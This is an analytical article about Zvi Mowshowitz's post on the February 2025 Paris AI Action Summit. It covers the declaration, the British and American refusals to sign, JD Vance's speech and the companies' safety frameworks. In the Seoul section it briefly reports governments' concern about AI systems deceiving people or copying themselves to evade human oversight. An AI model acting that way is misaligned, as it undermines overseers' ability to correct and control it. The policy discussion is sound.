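# Zvi Mowshowitz's "The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit" (2025)

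## The summits before Paris and the argument of the post

Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit* is a blog post about the AI Action Summit, an international meeting that France hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Mowshowitz published it on 12 February on his Substack newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, and on LessWrong, a forum that has long discussed the dangers of advanced AI. The Paris summit was the third in a series that the British government started at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Mowshowitz argues that governments, which had used the earlier summits to coordinate on AI safety, coordinated against it in Paris.

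Mowshowitz writes several posts a week, one of them a long round-up of AI news. In *Bet on it*, a podcast episode with Patrick McKenzie, he described his job as "rogue journalist about AI". He usually quotes what other people have posted, often on social media, and comments passage by passage. On his newsletter's information page, he warns readers that he shortens quotations, often corrects posts after sending them out, and cannot check every fact at the speed he works. He tries to avoid heavily political topics, but in the Paris post he attacks a sitting US administration over tariffs and foreign aid as well as AI.

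Mowshowitz believes that machines more capable than people could kill everyone, and that governments' current course probably leads to that outcome. Writers on the subject call this an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Catastrophic risk is a broader term that covers harm on the scale of mass death.

### Bletchley, November 2023

Britain convened the first summit to identify next steps for the safe development of "frontier AI", according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so which models qualify changes as the technology advances.

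Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Much of it concerns familiar matters such as privacy, bias and the digital divide between rich and poor countries. The new element was a paragraph on frontier AI, in which the signatories wrote that substantial risks might come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and accepted that the harm could be catastrophic. Mowshowitz describes the summit as a way for nations to coordinate "in the hopes that AI might not kill everyone". Some of its supporters did hope for that, but the text the governments signed was milder and did not mention extinction.

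Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. Such a scenario leaves "no clear path to regaining control", according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an expert survey that grew out of the Bletchley summit. The term therefore doesn't cover a chatbot that gives a wrong answer or a system that misbehaves until an engineer switches it off.

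The signatories agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks, and each country was to develop its own policies in response, suited to its circumstances. These commitments were not binding. Mowshowitz calls the text "the usual diplomatic drek" and credits it only for its core message, that there are risks and that policies will follow. The more practical results were separate from the text. Ministers' list of these for the UK Parliament included an agreement to test frontier models before and after release, and a "State of the Science" report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Britain also launched an AI Safety Institute, a public body for testing models and studying their risks, and pressed the leading companies to publish their safety policies.

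Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025), published by the British defence think tank RUSI, gives the fullest explanation of why people thought the Bletchley summit was promising. Ó hÉigeartaigh researches AI risk, and Mowshowitz quotes him more often than any other commentator. He argues that Bletchley was unique in taking seriously, at least implicitly, the possibility that the leading companies would succeed in building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Other forums, such as the United Nations and the OECD, already covered AI's wider social effects. Bletchley gave governments a place to discuss the most extreme possible effects, gave companies a place to present and improve their safety plans, and was meant to prepare for cooperation across geopolitical divides.

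### Seoul and the International AI Safety Report

South Korea and Britain held the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day, sixteen companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, along with Mistral AI from France and Zhipu AI from China. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the French summit. A safety framework is a company's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic calls its own a Responsible Scaling Policy.

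Under such a framework, a company assesses its model's capabilities before release and, where appropriate, during training. It sets thresholds in advance at which a severe risk would be intolerable without further protection, and it explains which safeguards would keep the risk below them. If a model reaches a threshold, the company follows a process it has already written down. The sixteen companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard is good enough.

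That sentence is strongly worded, but the commitments were voluntary and had no legal force. The companies set the thresholds themselves, with input from governments "as appropriate". They could change their approach later if they explained the change publicly, and they could withhold commercially sensitive details. In the UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Bengio welcomed the commitments and added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

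In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU described two AI capabilities that could pose severe risks. One was meaningful help to non-state actors in making or using chemical or biological weapons. The other was an ability or tendency to evade human oversight, for instance by an AI system deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers also planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds for such risks, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the French summit. The wording is soft, but this was the first time governments had agreed to develop shared thresholds, and the target date gave critics something definite to hold against the Paris organisers.

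Two details from Seoul complicate Mowshowitz's account of a promising process that France and the United States then wrecked. The ministers at Seoul gave innovation and inclusivity equal prominence with safety, and under those headings they discussed the energy use of data centres, help for small firms and linguistic diversity. Mowshowitz mocks the appearance of linguistic diversity in Paris, though it was already in the Seoul statement. China had also begun to distance itself. It sent representatives to Seoul, but it is not among the signatories of the ministerial statement listed in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* (2024). *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, reports that China did not sign the separate Seoul Declaration either. Mowshowitz mentions China's presence at Bletchley but not its missing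 signature at Seoul, which makes the decline in Paris look steeper than it was. He also places the companies' commitments on Responsible Scaling Policies at Bletchley. Some companies published policies around that time, but the joint commitment dates from Seoul.

The scientific work went better. The report promised at Bletchley came out in interim form for Seoul and in full in January 2025 as the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025). Ninety-six experts contributed, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, with both the US and China represented. The report summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it carries and how developers might reduce them, without recommending policies. France's minister for AI, Clara Chappaz, and her British counterpart wrote in a joint foreword: "There will be no adoption of this technology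 without safety: safety brings trust!"

Ó hÉigeartaigh reports that two weeks later, the organisers in Paris relegated discussion of the report to a back room, while participants discussed companies' frameworks and new security threats at sessions they had hastily arranged in hotels around the city. Bengio and colleagues nevertheless published a second edition in February 2026, in time for the next summit in India. They narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier, which brings it closer to Bletchley's original concern. The United States is not among the countries they list as represented on the new advisory panel.

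### A wider summit in Paris

France had changed the name from "AI Safety Summit" to "AI Action Summit" by May 2024, when the ministers in Seoul were using the new title. Mowshowitz blames the mood in Paris partly on two later events: Donald Trump's re-election, and the Chinese company DeepSeek unsettling Western governments with cheap and capable models. These may explain how far the tone shifted, but they cannot explain the earlier decision to broaden the agenda.

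The Paris summit was also much larger than the one at Bletchley. Britain had capped attendance there at 100 people representing 30 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, Laura Caroli's analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS. Paris drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, with around 100 side events over some ten days. The official themes were innovation and investment, culture, environmental sustainability and access to AI for poorer countries. Caroli observes that the size made consensus much harder to reach and suited France's aim of attracting money to its AI sector.

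There is a reasonable case for the larger format, since most countries have no frontier developer to regulate and their governments have more immediate questions about who gets access to the technology and how it will affect employment. The Bletchley signatories had also resolved to broaden their cooperation. But the French organisers could have added subjects without dropping safety, in which they showed little interest. Transformer's *Leaked*, an article in a newsletter on AI policy, reports that Anne Bouverot, who led the summit, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" for which there was no evidence. Peter Wildeford, in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, likewise concludes that France set out to change the topic from safety to opportunity.

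### The argument of the post

Mowshowitz begins with the history of the summits, which he says were "perhaps the most promising thing happening towards international coordination for AI Safety". He thinks that is now over.

His first piece of evidence is the summit's closing declaration, the "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet" of 11 February. He calls it worse than nothing because, as he reads it, it leaves out AI safety, the subject for which governments had created the summit series. Britain and the United States both refused to sign, and he approves only of Britain's reason. He then discusses the speech by the US vice-president, JD Vance, which he takes as proof that Washington had moved from neglecting AI safety to attacking it in public. He is angriest in this part of the post, and he devotes more space to Vance than to the declaration.

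Mowshowitz argues that France's motive was money, and Caroli's account supports him. President Emmanuel Macron used the event to present France as Europe's AI leader, advertised the country's nuclear power for data centres, and announced investment commitments of more than €109 billion. Mowshowitz also alleges regulatory capture by Mistral AI, meaning that public policy was bent to serve a firm it should govern. His evidence is a post by the journalist Shakeel Hashim pointing out that Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder, used to work with Macron, together with the complaint that French officials repeat the company's talking points. This shows that Mistral had access, but not that it helped reshape the summit. A government hoping to attract data centres already had reason to talk about opportunity. Ó hÉigeartaigh also makes the capture charge, in a social media post that Mowshowitz quotes. His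 longer essay for RUSI offers a less pointed explanation, that leaders wanted to signal their commitment to faster AI and were adapting to "post-election political realities".

Mowshowitz argues that the companies' safety frameworks are what remains of the summits. He reviews the newest ones, then considers when voluntary promises can be relied on and concludes that most of the necessary conditions are missing. Next he collects reactions from people who attended. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called Paris a "missed opportunity". Mowshowitz finds this too kind because he thinks the participants not only wasted a chance to build cooperation but were also tearing down what existed.

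The post ends less bleakly than the title of its penultimate section, "The Odds Are Against Us and the Situation is Grim", suggests. Mowshowitz says readers should accept that some amount of racing towards AGI now looks inevitable, look for other political routes, and neither panic nor despair. He does not quite settle how bad he thinks things are. Early on he writes that the dream of the summits "seems to be dead", and later that the hopes for international coordination are "utterly collapsing", but near the end he writes that he does not think all future cooperation is dead. A possible reason appears in the section on the declaration, where he says he first tried to write that the process could still recover but changed his mind as more news arrived.

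The post reflects the week in which it was written. Mowshowitz judged the declaration partly from the draft of 30 January that Transformer had obtained, and much of the rest of his verdict drew on social media posts. Most of the people he quotes already worried about catastrophic risk. An exception is the scholar Kate Crawford, who saw a split between those who wanted expansion without guard rails and a "public interest camp" concerned with labour, sustainability and oversight as well as safety. The language is harsh throughout. He accuses the US government of "cartoon villainy", calls one passage of Vance's speech lying, and writes that Macron sold out humanity for thirty pieces of silver. These phrases show how alarmed he was, but they also attribute motives that he had no way of knowing. Wildeford, whose dismay at the declaration appears in the post, was calmer in his own essay. He noted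 that the consensus on AI had been different in every year since 2022 and that such sweeping changes rarely last.

Readers on LessWrong did not all follow the advice about despair. In the comments under *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, one asked whether to stop saving and spend the money on holidays, given perhaps three to five years left. Someone replied that giving up would be an overreaction to politicians and chief executives behaving as they usually do. Others advised keeping money in reserve for a period of rapid change, and two said they had already shifted towards spending. Another commenter argued that anyone who expects AGI within five to ten years should plan on the US government doing almost nothing important until very late, and should have proposals ready for when the mood changes.

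## The declaration and the refusals to sign it

The Paris declaration is non-binding and consists of six short paragraphs and a list of signatories. In the final text, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories set six priorities. They want to widen access to AI to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and they want AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". They also want innovation without market concentration, and AI to have a good effect on jobs. The other two priorities are sustainability and better coordination of international governance.

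The declaration then lists three actions. The main one is a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator, which is to connect existing public and private projects and help them with data, computing power, auditing and finance. A footnote in the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the version from Macron's press office, names nine founding countries, including France, India, Germany and Kenya. The other two actions amount to further study. The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, with the International Energy Agency, and a network of observatories on AI and employment.

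Even people who worry about AI risk disagreed about this programme. Nick Moës of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, told Transformer that the energy observatory was an "important step forward" and the platform "promising". Herbie Bradley, formerly of Britain's AI Safety Institute, saw only platitudes, with nothing concrete on technical research or government testing of AI systems.

The declaration mentions safety several times, always briefly. Safety heads a list of questions for "global reflection" that also includes gender equality, linguistic diversity and intellectual property. In the fifth paragraph the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits as essential to cooperation on AI safety, and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". They promise to keep addressing risks to "information integrity" and to continue work on transparency. They do not mention catastrophic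 harm, loss of control, biological weapons or cyberattacks. The declaration also omits the *International AI Safety Report* and the risk thresholds that ministers at Seoul had hoped to propose in time for Paris.

### "Actively worse than nothing"

Mowshowitz wrote that the text had nothing about safeguards, transparency, safety frameworks, catastrophic risks "or even previous commitments". He is right about catastrophic risks, which matter most to his argument, but wrong about transparency and previous commitments. The early draft doesn't explain these errors, because Transformer printed it in full and it already included the fifth paragraph.

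The declaration only "notes" the commitments, though, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging them without endorsing them. The regulatory news service MLex saw an earlier draft in which governments promised "clear monitoring" of companies' progress on their commitments, but the final version omits that promise. MLex also reports that the declaration no longer mentions the work of the international network of AI safety institutes.

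Mowshowitz doesn't explain how a non-binding text could do active harm, beyond calling it a betrayal of the previous two summits. It may do harm because officials look to such declarations to see which subjects their governments still take seriously, and in this one dozens of governments let the Seoul target pass without comment. Without a declaration, the summits' most recent statements would still have been the stronger ones from Bletchley and Seoul. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, apparently reasoned similarly. It urged countries not to sign, according to Caroli's analysis for CSIS.

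The signatories did not, however, withdraw anything they had agreed before. They also reaffirmed plans for a UN dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel, either of which could take up the risks that the declaration leaves out. In *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources presented the declaration as building on the Bletchley and Seoul summits. That description is generous, since the declaration dropped the parts on frontier risk. Still, the evidence better supports calling the declaration a retreat than calling it damaging.

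### Who signed

Reports of the number of signatories vary between 57 and 61. The Canadian list has 60, made up of 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The Élysée's list of 11 February also numbers its countries up to 58, but it includes Estonia twice and omits Cambodia, so it names only 57. It also includes the UN, the OECD and other international bodies, several research institutes and non-profit groups, and one company, Hugging Face, for a total of 73 entries. Caroli gives 61 countries and regional blocs, which matches neither list. This may be an early count, since the Élysée was telling reporters that more countries might still join.

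China, India, Japan and all 27 EU member states signed the declaration individually, but the United States and Britain did not sign. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote for RUSI that several other countries from the Bletchley process had also refused. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey all signed at Bletchley and are absent from the Paris list, though they may not have refused to sign.

### Britain's reasons

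The prime minister's office explained the refusal the same day, saying that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". A spokesman added that the text did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security" and insisted, "This isn't about the US", according to a Press Association report published by LBC, *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025).

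Other accounts from the British side are hard to reconcile. A person close to the government called the wording "too restrictive", which is a different complaint from a lack of clarity, according to *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, Unique Tokens' copy of a Financial Times report. The minister responsible for AI spoke only of areas "that we didn't quite agree with", according to *UK just 'didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says* (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2025). When journalists asked whether Britain had followed Washington, the prime minister's spokesperson claimed not to know the American position, according to The Guardian's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI* (2025). This is hard to believe, because the American objections were already public and the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, who called the United States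 an "unignorable force", had said on the Monday that Britain was still negotiating, according to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*.

In April 2025 Baroness Kramer asked in the House of Lords which words the government would have removed from the declaration. The science minister, Lord Vallance, named none but offered to write to her with the details (Parallel Parliament, *AI*, 2025). Lord Effingham asked a similar question in July. In reply, the Minister for Gambling and Heritage repeated the February statement almost word for word, including the remark that Britain "agreed with much of" the declaration (Twycross, 2025).

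Britain's concern about security was probably a genuine reason for refusing to sign, but it was also a convenient one. John Tasioulas and two colleagues at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI attributed the refusal to alignment with the United States and an existing preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. A Labour MP told The Guardian that Britain had "little strategic room but to be downstream of US", and feared that American companies would otherwise cut off the AI Safety Institute's access to their newest models. But Britain joined a coalition on sustainable AI at the same summit, so it did not object to the language that most annoyed Washington. Kyle had also just promised to go ahead with mandatory testing of AI models, including American ones.

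Mowshowitz took the official explanation at face value and called it "the right reason to refuse". It only partly matches his own reason. Governments do treat AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks as national security problems, and the declaration addresses neither. But Britain did not complain that the text left out loss of control or extinction, and nobody who agreed with "much of" the declaration could have thought it worse than nothing. Some of the people he quotes were more doubtful. Connor Axiotes, for example, did not know how happy to be about the refusals, because neither government seemed to be taking a stand for safety.

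### American objections and the report in The Times

The US government did not publish a list of objections, so the evidence comes from journalists and unnamed officials. Storyfa's *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, a copy of an article in The Times of 11 February, reports that the Trump administration pressed to remove language about "inclusive" and "sustainable" AI. An official from a signatory country, present at the talks, told the Financial Times that the Americans had objected to references to multilateralism. The two explanations are compatible, and Caroli repeats both. One analyst, writing in Worldcrunch, doubted that any redrafting would have helped, since the administration was turning away from multilateral diplomacy altogether. Its later conduct fits that view. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* records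 that by the autumn US officials were openly opposing global AI governance at the UN, which they had not done in Paris.

Mowshowitz makes a more serious accusation, that the American delegation demanded the removal of the risk language and then refused to sign anyway because of the passages on inclusivity. This appears to rest on another report in The Times, relayed by Ó hÉigeartaigh, that the United States had stipulated that the statement must not refer to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. On social media Ó hÉigeartaigh went further, writing that the statement "cannot mention" these subjects, under American orders.

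The final text mentions two of the three subjects that the United States may have demanded be left out, the UN and the environment. It cites General Assembly resolutions, the UN's Global Digital Compact and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and calls for an international discussion on AI and the environment. If the United States did make all three demands, the French hosts rejected two of its demands, and this alone might explain why it didn't sign.

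The declaration omits only existential risk, which was already missing from an early draft. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* describes the final statement as identical to the leaked draft of 30 January, and the Élysée's text does match that draft apart from footnotes and the number of participating countries. Donald Trump had taken office only ten days before that draft. EU member states had seen a version on 14 January, while Joe Biden was still president, according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence for People* (2025). They discussed further drafts on 21 and 31 January and sent written comments.

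The new administration could have intervened in those ten days, or the French could have left the subject out from the start and the Americans merely insisted that it stay out. The January drafts might show which happened. MLex's early version shows that somebody weakened the passage on safety at some stage, but not who. Negotiators also seem to have kept adjusting the passage on global governance until late. In the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), dated 7 February, the signatories have "worked towards a mapping" of existing governance, while in both the leaked draft and the final text they only take note of discussions elsewhere.

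Mowshowitz therefore states a possibility as fact. His narrower claim, that the United States refused to sign for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk, is well supported. No account of the talks describes American officials asking for stronger language on safety.

### France, money and Mistral

If the Americans did not remove the risk language, the French are the most likely to have done so. Mowshowitz gives their motive as "Money, dear boy". Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in AI in France, and the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, followed with a €200 billion programme for Europe, three-quarters of it from companies and investors. Peter Wildeford joked in the post that the summit seemed to have succeeded as a fundraiser for France.

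The charge about Mistral is more specific. Cédric O, the co-founder whose past work with Macron Mowshowitz cites, had been France's digital minister, and Transformer describes participants sitting through endless promotion of Mistral and other French start-ups. Ó hÉigeartaigh saw a precedent in the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, where he believes Mistral also captured French policy. In the declaration, the signatories favour open models and warn against market concentration. Both positions would suit Mistral, which releases some of its models openly and competes with much larger American companies.

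Those parts would also suit India, Kenya and campaigners against big technology companies, so the fact that the text helps Mistral is poor evidence that Mistral shaped it. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, strongly supported France's plans for open, public-interest AI, but feared they would fail without an equally firm commitment to exposing how far the market favours a few technology giants.

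Anne Bouverot's remark that catastrophic risks were "science fiction" suggests a simpler explanation. If she saw no evidence for these risks, she would have left them out of the programme without any prompting from Washington or a start-up. Her opening address concentrated on sustainability, jobs and public infrastructure, and Macron's wish for investment would have given him little reason to overrule her. On this account the French failed seriously as hosts by misjudging the evidence, but they did not sell out.

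### Disappointment and approval

The draft leaked, so critics began condemning it before the summit started. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and a leading voice on AI risk, called the failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Bengio responded more politely after the summit. He praised the discussions of health and the environment, but said that the promised benefits depended on facing the risks of frontier models, and that the summit had "missed this opportunity".

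Dario Amodei, who called the summit a "missed opportunity", made a broader criticism. He wanted the next summit to address AI's risks, the coming economic upheaval and the need for democracies to keep the lead. That last aim is competitive, and it is in some tension with the cooperation across geopolitical lines that Mowshowitz valued in the Bletchley summit.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote of "really useful discussions" at the summit and of embracing AI's opportunities while mitigating its risks. Mowshowitz reads this as "very politely screaming that the house is on fire". Hassabis did have worries. He was predicting AGI within about five years, and said that weekend that economists, philosophers and social scientists should spend more time on what a world with AGI ought to look like. But a satisfied guest would write the same statement, and if faint praise is read as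 alarm, no polite remark could count against Mowshowitz's view.

Groups with little interest in extinction risk also criticised the summit. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that the declaration contained no means of holding technology companies "accountable for harms", according to UKTN's *Paris AI summit declaration not strong enough says Ada Lovelace* (2025). AI Now complained that the summit too often treated AI as a tool for sustainability and neglected the strain that data centres put on the climate. It also wanted workers to have a decisive say in whether and how employers use AI, whereas most of the proposals it heard in Paris were for retraining. Mowshowitz gives these critics little space and says that the remaining dissent was mostly about "ethical" risks. Their criticism weakens one defence of the summit, that France had set aside remote dangers to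 do serious work on present ones.

Some people welcomed the declaration's omission of existential risk. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *The Paris AI Summit*, called the declaration a "welcome shift" from the rhetoric of AI safety towards human rights, inclusivity, sustainability and the future of work. They argue that making AI raise workers' productivity instead of replacing them requires antitrust enforcement, public incentives and strong unions, and that safety is the wrong overall heading for such a programme. They also liked that the text left countries room to regulate differently. They still considered Paris a missed opportunity because the leading democracies had failed to agree on a common approach.

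Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, welcomed the summit's turn away from AI safety most bluntly, in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (2025). The title comes from the physicist Max Tegmark's complaint that Paris "guillotined" the process begun at Bletchley. MacCarthy thinks policymakers adopted the vague term "AI safety" partly to placate people who feared extinction, and that those fears distract from real dangers. He regretted the British and American refusals because two more signatures would have helped push speculative risks to the margins for good.

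The dangers MacCarthy considers real include amateurs making chemical or biological weapons, disinformation and powerful new cyberattacks. He wants public institutes to test models for them before release. Much of this was on the agenda at Bletchley and Seoul, and Mowshowitz would want it too. The two disagree about loss of control, which MacCarthy considers far-fetched but the Bletchley signatories had warned about. However, the declaration MacCarthy wanted Britain and America to sign does little to advance his own proposals. Of the dangers on his list, only disinformation appears in it, as "information integrity", and it contains no plan for testing models.

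## JD Vance's speech and the post's reply to it

JD Vance addressed the summit on its last day, 11 February, in a speech of about fifteen minutes. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". In the full transcript, Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he makes four points, on American leadership, regulation, ideological bias and workers.

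Vance wanted American AI to remain the world's "gold standard". He said the United States already had the chip designs, algorithms and applications, and that his government would make sure companies built the most powerful systems there, with American-made chips. He invited other countries to collaborate, provided international rules encouraged the technology.

His second point was that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". He said America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. He criticised the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers how online platforms handle content, and its data protection law, the GDPR. He said the GDPR's costs had led some small firms to block European users. In the speech's most quoted line, he said nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". He said countries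 would win it by building power plants and chip factories.

Vance cited, as examples of bias, AI image generators that had drawn a black George Washington and female American soldiers in the First World War. He promised that American AI would never restrict citizens' free speech. He also warned against buying cheap technology from authoritarian regimes, plainly meaning China, though he did not name it. He said AI would raise workers' productivity and wages, and he promised them better training and a "seat at the table" in major federal decisions.

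### Precaution

Mowshowitz calls Vance's speech "The Suicidal Accelerationist Speech" and writes that Vance opposes "taking any precautions whatsoever of any kind". Vance closed with an anecdote about holding the sword of the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution. He said such weapons were dangerous in the wrong hands but tools for liberty and prosperity in the right ones, and that if countries held back on "things like AI", they would endanger the project that Lafayette and the American founders began. Mowshowitz takes the anecdote as an implicit claim that AI is not dangerous at all.

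The post's quotation ends just before Vance said this did not mean "that all concerns about safety go out the window", though "focus matters". Earlier he had promised to protect American AI and chips "from theft and misuse", to work with allies to extend that protection, and to keep adversaries from acquiring AI capabilities that threaten everyone. These are precautions, so the charge is false as Mowshowitz words it. By comparing AI to a sword, Vance also treated it as dangerous, at least in an enemy's hands.

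But all of these precautions are against outsiders. Vance proposed nothing for cases where an American company's own model behaves in ways its developers did not intend, and he offered no policy to go with his remark about safety concerns. Mowshowitz describes the speech more accurately when he paraphrases Vance as believing that nothing can go wrong unless the wrong people get there first. That summary is fair, and it does not weaken his main complaint.

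Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI a few months earlier, found the speech more encouraging. In *Emergency blog post*, which he wrote at a Paris airport, he interprets Vance as thinking that any safety regulations should be light, should target only the most extreme risks, and should not serve Big Tech. He infers the preference for light rules from Vance's complaints about Europe, and the focus on extreme risks from the fact that Vance played down all the others. Brundage admits that this is partly inference and that Vance never quite said he was open to new regulation. He still thinks Vance acknowledged safety more clearly, in some respects, than the leaked draft of the declaration did.

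Brundage's interpretation is possible but generous, because its process of elimination works only if Vance had some remaining risk in mind. A politician who adds a reassuring sentence at the end of a speech may not. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, describes a "full-throated rejection" of precautionary regulation and mentions no exception. *An America First agenda for AI?*, in the conservative Christian magazine WORLD, is closer to Brundage's view. Its writer argues that Vance was separating bad regulation from good, and that by good regulation he meant rules that serve workers. That would mean Vance doesn't oppose all regulation, but it has little to do with extreme risks.

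Brundage had better evidence on security. Vance had mentioned AI and chips separately, so he presumably wanted to protect the companies' algorithmic secrets and the models' weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that a thief could use to run a copy. Brundage called security "the new safety" and said it was a long-neglected problem that both American parties could agree to work on. The word did prove more durable than "safety". Within weeks Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Michael Richards (2025) of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, welcomed the change as a sign that other countries were reframing the subject too.

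### Who asks for regulation

Vance also said that the people demanding the most aggressive regulation were "very often the people who already have an incumbent advantage", and that governments should ask whether a safety rule benefits the public or the company requesting it. The familiar economic argument is that compliance costs weigh more heavily on small firms, so a large company may welcome a rule that it can afford and its rivals cannot.

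Mowshowitz labels this passage "lying". He says that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon consistently and vehemently opposed all the relevant regulations, even more in private than in public. Anthropic and Elon Musk offered lukewarm support at best, and he thinks they hardly count as Big Tech.

California's SB 1047 is the best test, because it aimed to prevent catastrophic harm. The bill would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to adopt safety plans and to be able to shut their models down. That threshold excluded most of the start-ups and graduate students whom Vance said he wanted to protect. OpenAI opposed the bill in August 2024, arguing that it would slow innovation and that such rules belonged at the federal level. Google and Meta also objected. So did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups, so the dispute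 did not simply set large companies against small ones. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill. Newsom vetoed it that September.

Some evidence from 2023 counts against the post's reply. In May of that year Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most powerful models, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, endorsed licensing the same month. Google preferred to leave AI to existing regulators. Vance's theory predicts that incumbents will want rules like licensing. But by May 2025 Altman was telling senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Vance's claim had therefore been partly true, but most of the large companies acted differently once legislators proposed a binding bill.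 Mowshowitz exaggerates when he writes "consistently", and to justify "lying" he would need to show that Vance knew his claim was false.

Anthropic's support became firmer after Paris. It endorsed SB 53, a narrower Californian bill that makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. OpenAI wanted California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead, and Meta set up a political fund to help candidates who favoured lighter rules. In October David Sacks, who led AI policy at the White House, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering.

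By September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies were publicly asking for restraint. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that the industry must slow down, and Altman wrote that "we could lose control of the future to AI" (Sunil, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*, 2026). Vance told reporters that he felt "a little bit weird" about companies "begging the government to regulate them", and that it seemed like "a bit of a Trojan horse". He did not name any company or explain what it would gain (IANS, *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation*, 2026).

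Vance's account of who wants regulation was mostly wrong when he gave it in Paris, but it has become largely right. Mowshowitz's remark that Anthropic hardly counts is also out of date, since the company now makes some of the most capable models in the world. But Vance and Sacks have no better evidence about motives than before. A rule can suit a large company and still protect the public, and the way to tell is to check whom it exempts and what it would cost a smaller rival. Brundage, who shares the worry about capture, gave a reason in 2025 to doubt the cynical explanation, which was that company leaders and staff kept talking about catastrophic risk even though they had little to gain from it under this administration. The *International AI Safety Report* had also documented similar risks, apparently without industry influence.

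Mowshowitz makes his own charge of capture, writing that Marc Andreessen, the co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, and his allies are "seemingly puppeting the administration". Chronicles' *MAGA's Transhumanist Tension*, a critique from the traditionalist right, agrees, at least about Vance. It describes Vance's and Andreessen's views on AI as identical and notes that both men belong to the Rockbridge Network, a private group of businessmen and political operatives. Their shared membership shows that Andreessen could reach Vance, but not that Vance got his opinions from him. Vance's remarks about labour also fit the theory poorly, since Brundage placed him closer to the economic populists than to the technology right.

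### Jobs

Vance predicted that AI would make people more productive, then said "It will never replace human beings." Mowshowitz agrees about productivity but calls the second claim "super wrong". He writes that AI was already replacing some people, such as translators. He grants that it was probably creating jobs on balance in early 2025, but thinks nothing guarantees this will last, and he regards Vance's confidence as based on faith. The objection is stronger for anyone who expects AGI, which would by definition be able to do most office work.

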